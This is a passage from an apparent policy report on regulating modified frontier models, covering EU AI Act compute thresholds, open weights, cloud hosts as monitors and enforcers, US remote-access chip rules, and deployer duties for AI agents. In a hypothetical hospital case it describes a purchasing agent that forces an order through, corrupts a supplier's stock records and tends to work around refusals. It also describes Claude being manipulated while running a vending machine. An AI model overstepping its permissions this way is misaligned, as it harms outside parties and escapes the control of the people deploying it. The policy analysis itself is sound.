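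Downstream developers could face stronger liability in the EU. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. They want the same test to decide who is a provider under the AI Act and who is a manufacturer under the directive. A single test would be simpler for companies, but any dangerous modification it missed would be missed under both laws.

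### A recommendation in stages

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start by publishing guidance. They say a government that regulates upstream developers should require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and to add safeguards where feasible. Meanwhile, it should monitor for harm from modified models, and impose binding rules on some downstream developers if guidance and upstream duties prove insufficient.

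They sketch how a regulator might choose those developers. The law would already have to cover the original model. It would then also cover a downstream developer that had significantly altered the safeguards, on purpose or knowingly, or that had other reasons to believe its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Such a reason might be a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The downstream developer would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

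This would spare most downstream developers, but it has a gap. The bank that unknowingly weakened its model's safeguards may have had no reason to suspect a problem. It would not be covered unless someone required or persuaded it to test the model again. Guidance could persuade well-meaning companies to retest, which is a good reason to publish it first.

Waiting for evidence of harm is also a weak plan if incident reports rarely record whether somebody had modified the model, because a regulator could wait for years and learn very little. Requiring the reports to name the original model and any known modifications would help, and would be a much smaller burden than requiring a safety case. But waiting for the first case would be a mistake for harms that could kill thousands of people, however good the reports were.

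Medicine and aviation have dealt with similar problems for longer. Williams and colleagues note that a company selling a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and the UK, the maker of a licensed drug can make minor changes after notifying the regulator but needs approval for major ones. By analogy, a downstream developer might have to show that its version passes the same safety tests as the original model.

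Aviation is a closer comparison than generic drugs, because a generic is meant to work just like the original, whereas a downstream developer wants its model to be different. A company that wants to fit fuel-saving winglets to an approved aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the winglets and their effect on the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter requirements, while a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate.

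Both systems depend on a regulator having approved the original product. California, New York, Illinois and the EU don't issue type certificates for frontier models, so a regulator there would have nothing to supplement. It could use the original developer's safety case instead, but that would be only as reliable as the developer that wrote it. The effects of fine-tuning on a model are also far harder to predict than the effects of a winglet on an aircraft.

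### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under EU law, a downstream developer can become the provider of a modified model, but the AI Act does not specify when. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), the European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

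For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes the model with 6 × 10²³ operations, or 1% of the original compute, is far below the threshold. If the company used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40%, the Commission would normally consider it the provider of the modified model.

The European Commission chose a relative line because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the model, N, multiplied by the amount of training data, D. A modifier that further trains the whole model works with the same N, so N cancels out:

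(N × D for the modification) ÷ (N × D for the original) = new data ÷ original data

A modifier therefore crosses the line, roughly, by training the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. The same fraction applies to large and small models, so the line is higher for a model originally trained on more data, although a large original dataset does not make a small dangerous one safer.

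If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is a sixth of the threshold in the example. A company that used 10²⁵ operations to modify the model in that example would not be a provider if the original developer had published its compute figure, but it would take on a provider's duties if the figure were secret and it couldn't estimate it.

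A modifier who counts as a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. Because the model in the example exceeds the 10²⁵ operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission justifies placing these duties on the modifier by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. Pacchiardi and colleagues' evidence suggests that the original provider may not be able to foresee the effect of a much smaller modification either, yet no one else takes on the provider's duties when the modification is that small.

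It isn't always clear who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the weights stay with the developer, and the European Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the change. The developer might then remain responsible for a change that its customer designed, which would keep the arrangement close to the two-party model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a developer's own later training never creates a new model.

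A company can also become a provider without modifying a model. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, but a start-up elsewhere builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway. The European Commission would treat the start-up as the model's provider. The start-up would then have to provide documentation about training that it did not carry out and may know almost nothing about.

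The AI Act has a separate rule for finished AI systems, under which the purpose can matter more than the technology. Schnurr gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chat system to a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not retrained anything. It is much less clear whether this happens if its staff only use the chat system to summarise CVs. Nobody has ever assessed a general-purpose system for one particular purpose, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring a change.

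The one-third threshold still appears to apply after the July 2026 changes to the AI Act. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a new version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives one third, and adds that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office said in a separate set of answers that duties may depend on the level of modification and on who has operational control, which could mean that factors other than compute matter. None of this guidance binds the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

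For now, EU oversight focuses on the original developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and that one set covered safety, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

### Does compute track risk?

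Some invented modifications of the same model, trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, show how far compute and risk can come apart.

| Modification | Training compute used | Share of original | Over the one-third line? | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up adds tools for placing orders | None | 0% | No | Higher, because the model can now act on other companies' systems |
| A company fine-tunes on a small dataset that weakens the safeguards | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.01% | No | Possibly much higher |
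| A bank fine-tunes on its own documents | 6 × 10²³ | 1% | No | Probably small, if the bank tests the safeguards again |
| A laboratory trains the model on texts in many more languages | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes | Probably small |

Only the laboratory would become a provider, although its modification is one of the least worrying. Lowering the threshold to 1% or even 0.1% would cover many more companies like the bank but still miss both of the riskier cases. The start-up did no training, so it could not reach any threshold based on training compute.

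Compute still has practical advantages. A company can estimate it before starting work, without first building and testing the modified model. A very large modification also gives a company more opportunity to change what the model can do. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and that few modifications currently reach its threshold, which it intends mainly for a future in which modifiers use more compute. Companies can also stop just below a threshold or find ways to get the same result with less training.

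Measuring behaviour directly would be more relevant. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing the original and modified models across a range of abilities, or comparing their answers to each question in a shared set. This could catch the model with weakened safeguards if the questions included dangerous requests. It would be harder to apply to the start-up's agent, because the study leaves open how far to count tools and other software around a model. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference is too large, and testing every modification would be expensive.

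Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with a structured search for new or greater risks. This would catch dangerous changes that use little compute, but a developer would have to carry out the search before knowing whether the law applies. A bank with lawyers and engineers can manage that, but one person working at home may not be able to. They propose simpler compliance for small companies, though not lighter liability.

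Williams and colleagues likewise use compute as only one of several warning signs. They suggest a high starting threshold of a tenth of the compute at which the law begins to cover the original models. If the law applies from 10²⁵ operations, their threshold would be 10²⁴, a twentieth of the Commission's threshold in the example. Their question about whether a company knowingly altered the safeguards seems more useful than either number, because it identifies the companies most likely to do serious damage and the others can answer it with almost no effort.

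### When the weights are public

A developer that keeps its model behind an API has some control over what happens after release, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights.

A two-party regime can still do a lot before a model is released. Since other people may remove the model's safeguards, the regulator can require the developer to find out what the model can do without them. If it could do serious harm, the regulator can require the developer to keep the weights private, provided the law gives it that power. If the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards, modified versions of it need less attention. Williams and colleagues would consider exempting the developers of those versions from the duty that otherwise follows from altering safeguards.

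A developer can test only the modifications it thinks of. Suppose that, two years after release, somebody invents a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of five. On the tasks it improves, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would then perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁶. A regulator therefore needs a wider margin of safety for open weights than for a model behind an API, where the developer could respond to the new technique. A wide margin would keep some harmless models private, and researchers and small companies would lose the use of them.

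The EU exempts providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and certain other information, from preparing technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it will rarely help a frontier developer.

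For less capable models, however, the exemption discourages upstream developers from using their licences to prohibit dangerous modifications. The European Commission says that a free and open-source licence must let anyone alter the model without restrictions, so a developer that prohibited the removal of safeguards would lose the exemption. Such a prohibition may not add much safety, because people who intend harm will ignore a licence.

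After a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator can fine it for breaking the rules, which may influence its next decision, but the regulator cannot get the copies back. This undermines the enforcement pyramid, which relies on companies being able to fix violations after a warning. Because the developer cannot reverse the release, a warning letter afterwards is useless for that model, and any real pressure has to come beforehand.

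Under multi-actor theory, the regulator would turn to the parties that remain. The most obvious is the repository from which people download models, which can remove a dangerous model or refuse to list a model that lacks proper documentation. On Kraakman's conditions, though, the repository is an unreliable gatekeeper, because anyone who has a copy of a model can share it by other means.

Better records would help when modifiers are honest. Williams and colleagues describe the EU's food law, under which each business must be able to identify who supplied a product and who received it next. A downstream developer can usually say which model it started from, so tracing a fault back to its source is feasible, although many models have no model card. Tracing a fault forward is much harder, because a developer that finds a serious fault in its open model can publish a warning but has no list of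 the people who need to read it.

Open weights also let more people find such a fault. Independent researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, and downstream developers can repair their own versions. A two-party account would overlook this advantage of having many centres of knowledge. But once the weights are released, no one, including the original developer, can withdraw the faulty version from use.

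If someone downloads a model's weights, modifies them and runs the result on their own computers, there is no intermediary in the AI value chain for the regulator to enlist as a gatekeeper, which multi-actor governance relies on. The regulator has to deal directly with the modifier, whom it probably can't identify. Open weights are also a problem for two-party governance, because the original developer no longer controls the model.

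Someone outside the value chain may still be able to block misuse of a modified model. A person who gets advice on explosives from the model still needs the chemicals, and Williams and colleagues describe an EU regulation that requires sellers to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions. Making fake images requires no such ingredient, so this kind of check doesn't help there. For a very large model, the scarce ingredient may be the computing power to run it, which many modifiers would have to rent.

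## Cloud hosts as monitors and enforcers

A developer that rents computing power depends on its cloud host, which can measure its use and cut it off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that governments should use this dependence to oversee frontier AI. Cloud hosts would monitor their largest customers on the regulator's behalf, much as banks watch for money laundering. This would supplement the rules for developers. It would not affect most customers, who never rent enough chips to train or run a frontier model.

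### Four roles for a host

Under the proposal, a host would have four roles:

| Role | What the host would do | What it already has | What it cannot learn without customers' code or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Control of the buildings, hardware and network | Whether the customer's own software is secure |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their computing use | Names, payment details, chips rented, hours of use, power use | Which models the customer trained, and for what purpose |
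| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether their claims are true | The same records, and often measurements of how hard the chips are working | Which training data the customer used, or whether it ran a safety test |
| Enforcer | Limit computing power or cut it off | Control of every account | Which account is running a forbidden model |

The host and the developer must share responsibility for security. The host secures the data center and keeps customers' data separate, while the developer decides which of its employees can access the model's weights. Heim and colleagues think that precautions by both can keep out opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not government-backed hackers, and suggest higher security standards for hosts with enough chips to train a frontier model.

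Record keeping would take the least new work, since hosts already keep most of these records. Governments could use combined figures to track the growth of AI computing, and investigators could use a single customer's records after an accident. In the hospital purchasing agent's case, the records could link an account to the start-up, but they wouldn't show that the agent had corrupted the supplier's stock records.

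A host acting as a verifier must check developers' claims as well as store information. If a developer says it is training several small models that the law doesn't cover, for example, the host could check whether the developer's chips are exchanging data as they would if they were all training one large model.

As an enforcer, the host could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could also slow down a suspicious job during an investigation, or close the account. Stopping a single dangerous model is much harder than closing an account, because the host normally doesn't know which models a customer is running. To stop the hospital's agent, the host would probably have to disconnect the start-up, whose other customers would lose their agents too.

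### Checking who the customer is and what it is doing

Customer identification, often called "know your customer", means finding out which company is renting the chips and who ultimately owns it. Customers can fake much of the information hosts collect at sign-up. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts adopt the stricter checks banks make on risky clients for the few customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model. These checks can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

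Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running without reading its code. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier model training to be recognisable because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular data exchange between them and little internet traffic. They proposed that the host ask large customers what they intend to run, compare the answer with the workload's pattern and investigate any mismatch.

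One classifier reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart across ten types of model, but that accuracy would not be enough by itself. Suppose a host runs 10,000 AI jobs a year, and ten of them are training runs that the law covers. If the classifier is right about 95% of both covered and uncovered jobs, it would find nine or ten of the covered runs but also wrongly flag about 500 other jobs, so fewer than one warning in fifty would be correct. The host can avoid most of these errors by first checking how many chips each job uses. If only 30 jobs, including the ten covered runs, use enough chips to matter, the classifier would wrongly flag about one.

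A developer could disguise a training run, for instance by leaving chips partly idle. Heim and colleagues point out that this wastes expensive computing, perhaps enough to deter many developers. But a developer would weigh that waste against the cost of obeying the law. If disguising a €100 million training run adds 30% to its cost, the developer pays an extra €30 million, which still saves €70 million if compliance would have cost €100 million.

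Compute accounting estimates how much computing a customer has used:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity used

Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. The customer could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Using 40% of the chips' capacity, it would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's and New York's laws. At 35%, it would perform about 9.1 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The host knows the number and type of chips and the length of the rental from its billing records, but not the share of capacity used, which it has to measure on the chips or estimate from signs such as power use. Even an exact total doesn't show whether the customer trained one model or ten, so the host also has to classify the workloads.

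A developer could also divide a training run among several hosts. Heim and colleagues argue that each generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten hosts to keep each one's share under a threshold set just above existing models. This holds for a run ten times the threshold, but a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need only two hosts. The hosts could detect a divided run by comparing records, though sharing customer information may cause problems under competition law.

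Hosts can't answer some questions with any of these methods. For example, a host can't tell from power use whether a developer trained a model on data about viruses. Confidential computing may eventually help. It uses chips with a sealed area that can produce evidence about the code that ran inside it without revealing the code. A developer might use this evidence to prove to its host that it had run a particular safety test. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques for this purpose.

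### How far hosts resemble banks

Under anti-money-laundering law, banks must identify their customers, keep records and act to stop illicit payments. Criminals try to avoid detection by splitting a large payment into small ones that banks don't have to report, and a developer might split a training run in the same way. Heim and colleagues think cloud hosts could do a similar job to banks more easily in one respect, because far fewer companies can host a frontier model than can give a criminal a bank account.

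In other respects, hosts have a harder task than banks. A bank can usually see who receives a payment, but a host that rents out chips can't see who will use the finished model. Most governments also want to stop terrorists from moving money, whereas some may try to attract AI companies by regulating them less. Banks' experience is therefore better evidence that a private company can identify its customers than that it can judge what they are building.

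### What US law requires of hosts

US policy on identifying cloud customers began as a response to cyberattacks from abroad. In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring American hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended this requirement to foreign resellers of those hosts' services, and directed the department to make hosts report foreign customers who train large AI models. The Department of Commerce (2024) then proposed a single rule to carry out both orders.

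The proposal covered only foreign customers because it relied on the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions, so hosts would not have had to report an American developer such as OpenAI. Biden's order required American developers to report their own large training runs, and Heim and colleagues wanted hosts to check those reports.

Industry groups objected to the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said that the proposal's definition of a provider did not account for who has access to customer information. A host that sells through a reseller, for example, may never deal with the final customer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought that programmes to deter abuse of cloud services would work better than identifying customers.

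In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, one of the proposal's two foundations. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein still classified customer identification as "in flux".

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has since adopted a different kind of rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round American export controls by renting chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US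 arms embargo.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A foreign host needs permission before it starts giving restricted customers this much computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Hosts that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

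This creates a chain of intermediaries in which the chip supplier checks the host and the host checks its customers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reportedly goes further by refusing to sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese customers (ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC).

The November rule is a poor substitute for oversight of frontier models. Its threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of capacity, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, but only if they have ties to particular countries. It does not require a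 host to report an American developer, however dangerous the developer's model is.

| Duty on cloud hosts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report foreign customers who train large AI models | Proposed in 2024, not enacted; the order behind it was revoked in 2025 |
| Verify the identity of all foreign customers | Proposed in 2024, not enacted |
| Get a licence before giving companies from China and certain other countries large amounts of computing power from data centres abroad | In force since 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing services |
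| Check whether customers of foreign data centres have ties to those countries | Expected under the November rule |
| Identify American customers who train frontier models, and verify their reports | Proposed by researchers |
| Obtain government approval before hosting a frontier training run | Proposed by researchers |

Even the duties in force may not last in their present form. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau now seems to claim that authority by rule, without a new statute. The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security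 Act* (2026)) but had not passed the Senate by mid-November. The bureau also says that a 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which may surprise companies that built a business on them.

### What an independent host adds to deterrence

In the earlier example of the deterrence condition, a developer faced a maximum fine of €600 million and a 10% chance of detection, so the expected fine was €60 million. Now suppose that its cloud host independently detects and reports 30% of violations.

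A violation goes undetected only if both the regulator and the cloud host miss it, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. The chance of detection therefore rises to 37%, and the expected fine to €222 million. A developer that would have broken a rule costing €100 million to follow now has a reason to comply, although the regulator has not hired anyone or raised the fine.

These invented figures overstate how much the host adds, for two reasons. First, the host and the regulator may notice the same violations. If the host's 30% included everything the regulator would have found, the combined chance of detection would be only 30% and the expected fine €180 million. Second, the host can detect only some kinds of violation. It might notice an unreported training run, but if a developer hid a bad safety test result, the host would add almost nothing to the regulator's 10%.

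### Hosts with a stake in the developer

Unlike the host in the example, many real hosts would have reasons not to report everything they find. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place inside the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

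A host that has invested in a developer loses money when the developer is fined, because its shares fall in value. If it owns 25% of the developer, a €600 million fine costs it about €150 million. If the regulator would discover the host's silence 20% of the time, the penalty for silence would have to exceed €750 million, more than the developer's own fine, to make reporting worthwhile. The penalty would have to be even higher if the developer also rented a lot of chips from the host.

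A cloud company that sells access to a developer's model has similar reasons to keep quiet, because an order to withdraw the model would stop the cloud company's own sales and leave its customers without a service.

A host such as Google, which competes with some of its own cloud customers, might instead report too much, because an investigation could delay a competitor's release. The regulator would then have reason to discount the host's warnings, and the developer would have reason to hide as much as possible from the host.

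A developer that is its own host has no independent host to report it. The following table shows how the expected fine changes under invented reporting rates, assuming that every host could detect 30% of violations.

| Relationship between host and developer | Violations on which the regulator acts because of the host | Total chance of detection | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 37% | €222 million |
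| Rival, and the regulator trusts half of its reports | 15% | 23.5% | €141 million |
| Investor or reseller that reports one violation in six | 5% | 14.5% | €87 million |
| The same company | 0% | 10% | €60 million |

If compliance costs €100 million, the developer complies when its host is independent or a rival, but not when the host is a reluctant investor or reseller. A regulator that assumed every host was independent would most overestimate how strongly it deters the developers with the closest ties to their hosts.

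Heim and colleagues suggest several remedies, including protection for whistleblowers, licences for hosts, rules to keep hosts independent of their customers, and limits on the partnerships most likely to lead to collusion. Forcing a host to sell its shares in a developer would remove one conflict of interest but could deprive the developer of money and chips. Protecting whistleblowers is probably a better first step, since they can report a violation even when every senior manager wants to hide it.

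For companies that run their own data centres, Heim and colleagues mention direct inspection. They also insist that a company should not escape its duties by calling its computing use internal. A law could require a developer to keep the records that an outside host would have kept. But an inspector would have to check those records, so the regulator would lose the main advantage of having someone else do the monitoring.

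### Confidentiality

A host that monitors its customers closely might learn, without reading any code, when a competitor began a large training run or roughly how big the new model is. Heim and colleagues would limit the damage by having hosts keep most information to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects developers from the government better than from a rival host.

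Foreign customers must also consider what the host's government might demand. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work when told to. Hosts may therefore lose foreign business under a reporting duty, even if officials never abuse it. Curl and Rozenshtein mention the danger that officials could have computing cut off for domestic companies the governing party dislikes. The appeals process in Heim and colleagues' scheme would reduce that danger, but a developer whose training run had stopped might lose months while it appealed.

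### Moving to another country

Developers could avoid a strict country's hosts by renting chips elsewhere. Chinese companies have already done something similar. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the United States restricted sales to China, and that data centres in those countries rented computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the chips probably also reached China illegally, so the imports don't show how much computing power Chinese companies obtained by renting.

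The November rule deals with this by tying its requirements to the chips. A Malaysian host has no general duty to obey American law, but it needs American chips and can lose access to them. Heim and colleagues had suggested a similar "club" of countries, in which governments that wanted advanced chips would have to adopt common standards for hosts. This approach gives the United States a lot of influence while its chips are better than the alternatives, but it also gives other countries a reason to develop their own.

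So far the United States has used this influence to restrict who rents chips. Using it to make foreign hosts report dangerous training runs would be harder, because the hosts would need to know much more about their customers' work, and their governments would have to accept American access to the reports.

### From training models to running them

Hosts are best at noticing large, long training runs, but these runs may become a less reliable sign of danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that models increasingly gain abilities after training, through extra computing while they answer or through added tools and memory. Companies can also compress a model's abilities into a smaller model that runs on an ordinary computer.

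Ansari suggests that a model might gain an ability with 10²⁴ operations of training instead of 10²⁶ if it uses more computing to answer each question. In the earlier compute-accounting example, about 300 chips could do that training in 100 days. A host looking for customers with tens of thousands of chips would miss it. The rest of the computing would happen later, spread over many users and perhaps many hosts.

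Running a model at scale still takes a lot of chips, so hosts would keep some of their influence. They could measure how much computing power a model's operator uses and cut off its service. But identifying the few companies that want to train frontier models is much easier than identifying everyone behind many small requests, many of which come from other software. Monitoring those requests would also intrude on users' private conversations, a problem hosts can mostly avoid when they monitor training.

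Ansari assesses twenty ways to govern AI while it is running, by monitoring it, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits on it. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. That rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it would work as regulation. Ansari finds that these methods can be relied on only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second researcher rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

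The study therefore supports using hosts to police some users, but not relying on a host that is itself determined to break the rules. It also gives a reason to monitor how much computing a customer uses to run models as well as to train them. Neither measure helps with a small model run on someone's own computer.

### Intermediary, regulated party or both?

Heim and colleagues describe hosts as both intermediaries and agents, because hosts pass on computing power from chips that other companies make, but also choose their customers and set their prices. Whether a host is an intermediary in the regulatory sense depends on the duty. A host is an intermediary when it checks that a developer has reported a training run, because the regulator is trying to influence the developer. If the law requires the host to protect its data centre from thieves, the regulator is trying to influence the host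 itself, which makes it a regulated party.

The November rule makes foreign hosts both regulated parties and monitors. They need a licence for certain services of their own, and they are expected to find out who owns their customers. A host required to monitor others will usually be regulated itself, since the regulator must be able to find and punish a host that fails to do so. This should be manageable because few hosts are large enough to matter. An inspector could compare a host's reports with its bills and electricity use, which are hard to falsify consistently.

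An independent host, like a paid auditor, adds more than a second two-party relationship, because the developer's compliance can depend on how diligent the host is. But a developer with its own data centre doesn't need anyone else's chips, so no outside host can meet Kraakman's requirement that a gatekeeper be able to prevent misconduct reliably. The two-party model is accurate for that developer, and the regulator has to inspect the computers itself.

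## Deployers, users and outsiders when AI systems act on their own

The cloud company in the hospital case could measure how much computing the purchasing agent used, but it could not tell that the agent was forcing an order through. The hospital could have restricted the agent's access to the ordering system. The supplier could only repair the damage afterwards.

The EU's AI Act places duties on more of these parties than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do. It is therefore a good test of how much regulating more parties achieves when software acts without a person approving each step.

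### Whom the AI Act addresses

The Act has three main roles, and it treats users and outsiders quite differently from the companies that fill those roles.

| Party | In the hospital case | What the AI Act asks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. If the model has systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents |
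| Provider of an AI system | Start-up | If the system is high-risk, manage its risks, make it accurate and robust, design it so that people can oversee it, register it and report serious incidents |
| Deployer | Hospital | If the system is high-risk, follow the instructions, keep logs, monitor the system, have competent staff oversee it and suspend it if serious risks appear |
| Private user | None | Nothing |
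| Affected outsider | Supplier | Nothing, though it may complain to a national authority |

EU law classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use, such as in education or the administration of justice. The duties on high-risk systems apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for some systems. Until then, most of the duties that matter for frontier AI fall on model providers, so in practice EU law is closer to the two-party model than its list of roles suggests.

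Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has no duties under the Act, but an accountant who uses the same chatbot for clients is a deployer. Even users without duties can have a large effect on what an agent does. When the Wall Street Journal let Anthropic's model Claude run a vending machine at its headquarters, Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish, partly because people could easily manipulate it. A legal duty on users would be a strange remedy for this kind of manipulation. It would also do little about serious misuse, since a spy who turns an agent against a foreign company is already breaking the law.

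Model providers must give companies building on their models documentation that provides a "good understanding" of the models' abilities and limits. Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act says little about what such an understanding requires. A provider could state that its model performs well on most tasks and add a few general warnings. The start-up could complain to the AI Office if it suspected a violation, but it has few ways to demand more detail.

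The information also reaches the hospital indirectly, because the developer informs the start-up, which then writes instructions for the hospital. The hospital would learn of the model's tendency to look for ways around obstacles only if the developer had mentioned it and the start-up had thought it relevant to ordering bandages. The supplier would receive neither the developer's information nor the start-up's instructions.

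The July 2026 amendments help when a company puts a system to a new, high-risk use. If the hospital used its purchasing agent to sort applications for nursing jobs, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system under the rule on modifiers. The start-up would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give the hospital access for testing. But the start-up would owe none of this if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its agent for high-risk uses.

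### One authority and one company at a time

The AI Act applies to multiple actors, but its enforcement looks more like a set of two-party relationships. The authority that supervises the start-up checks the company's risk management and can order corrections. If the real problem is that the developer disclosed too little, that authority has to involve the AI Office, which supervises the developer separately.

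The duties themselves are less separate than this. A start-up that must help people interpret its system's output and notice failures needs detailed information about the underlying model, so its ability to comply depends partly on the developer, even if the start-up's duty and the authority's behaviour stay the same. Under the test that distinguished a paid auditor from a second regulated company, this is more than two separate relationships.

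Enforcing the duties in pairs can leave a gap. The provider of a high-risk system must either build in ways for people to oversee it or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer must assign competent staff and follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues think this does not clearly require the deployer to set up complex oversight. Suppose the start-up recommends that a second person review every job application the agent rejects, which would require new software. The hospital appoints a trained manager but never buys the software. Both might have complied even though nobody reviews the rejections. A court could close this gap by interpreting the duty to follow instructions more strictly.

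The Act gives outsiders no right to sue over such gaps, so the supplier would have to rely on other law, such as product liability. It could also complain to the authority, which would decide whether to investigate.

### Why agents strain the scheme

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes AI systems have stable risks and clear boundaries, which lets lawmakers assign each risk to a role in advance. An agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and where it works, and these can change after the provider has finished its paperwork.

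They complain that deployers have perhaps the most control over an agent in use but face only light duties. They also complain that the Act expects downstream companies to manage risks that they lack the information to see. These complaints can both be true, because deployers control some things and lack information about others. The hospital can set a spending limit or withhold a password without knowing how the developer trained the model, but it needs the developer's help to find out whether the model tends to work around a refusal. A sensible law could require the hospital to set the spending limit and the developer to provide the information.

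The Act's reliance on intended use is also a problem for general-purpose agents, which can do many jobs. In one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This would close a loophole but make no difference to the purchasing agent, which is probably not high-risk. The damage that agent did to the supplier had little to do with its category of use.

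Several agents together can also cause harm that none would cause alone. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a financial adviser in which separate agents, each with its own model, analyse data, plan trades, execute them and assess risk. Testing each model separately may miss behaviour that appears only when the agents work together.

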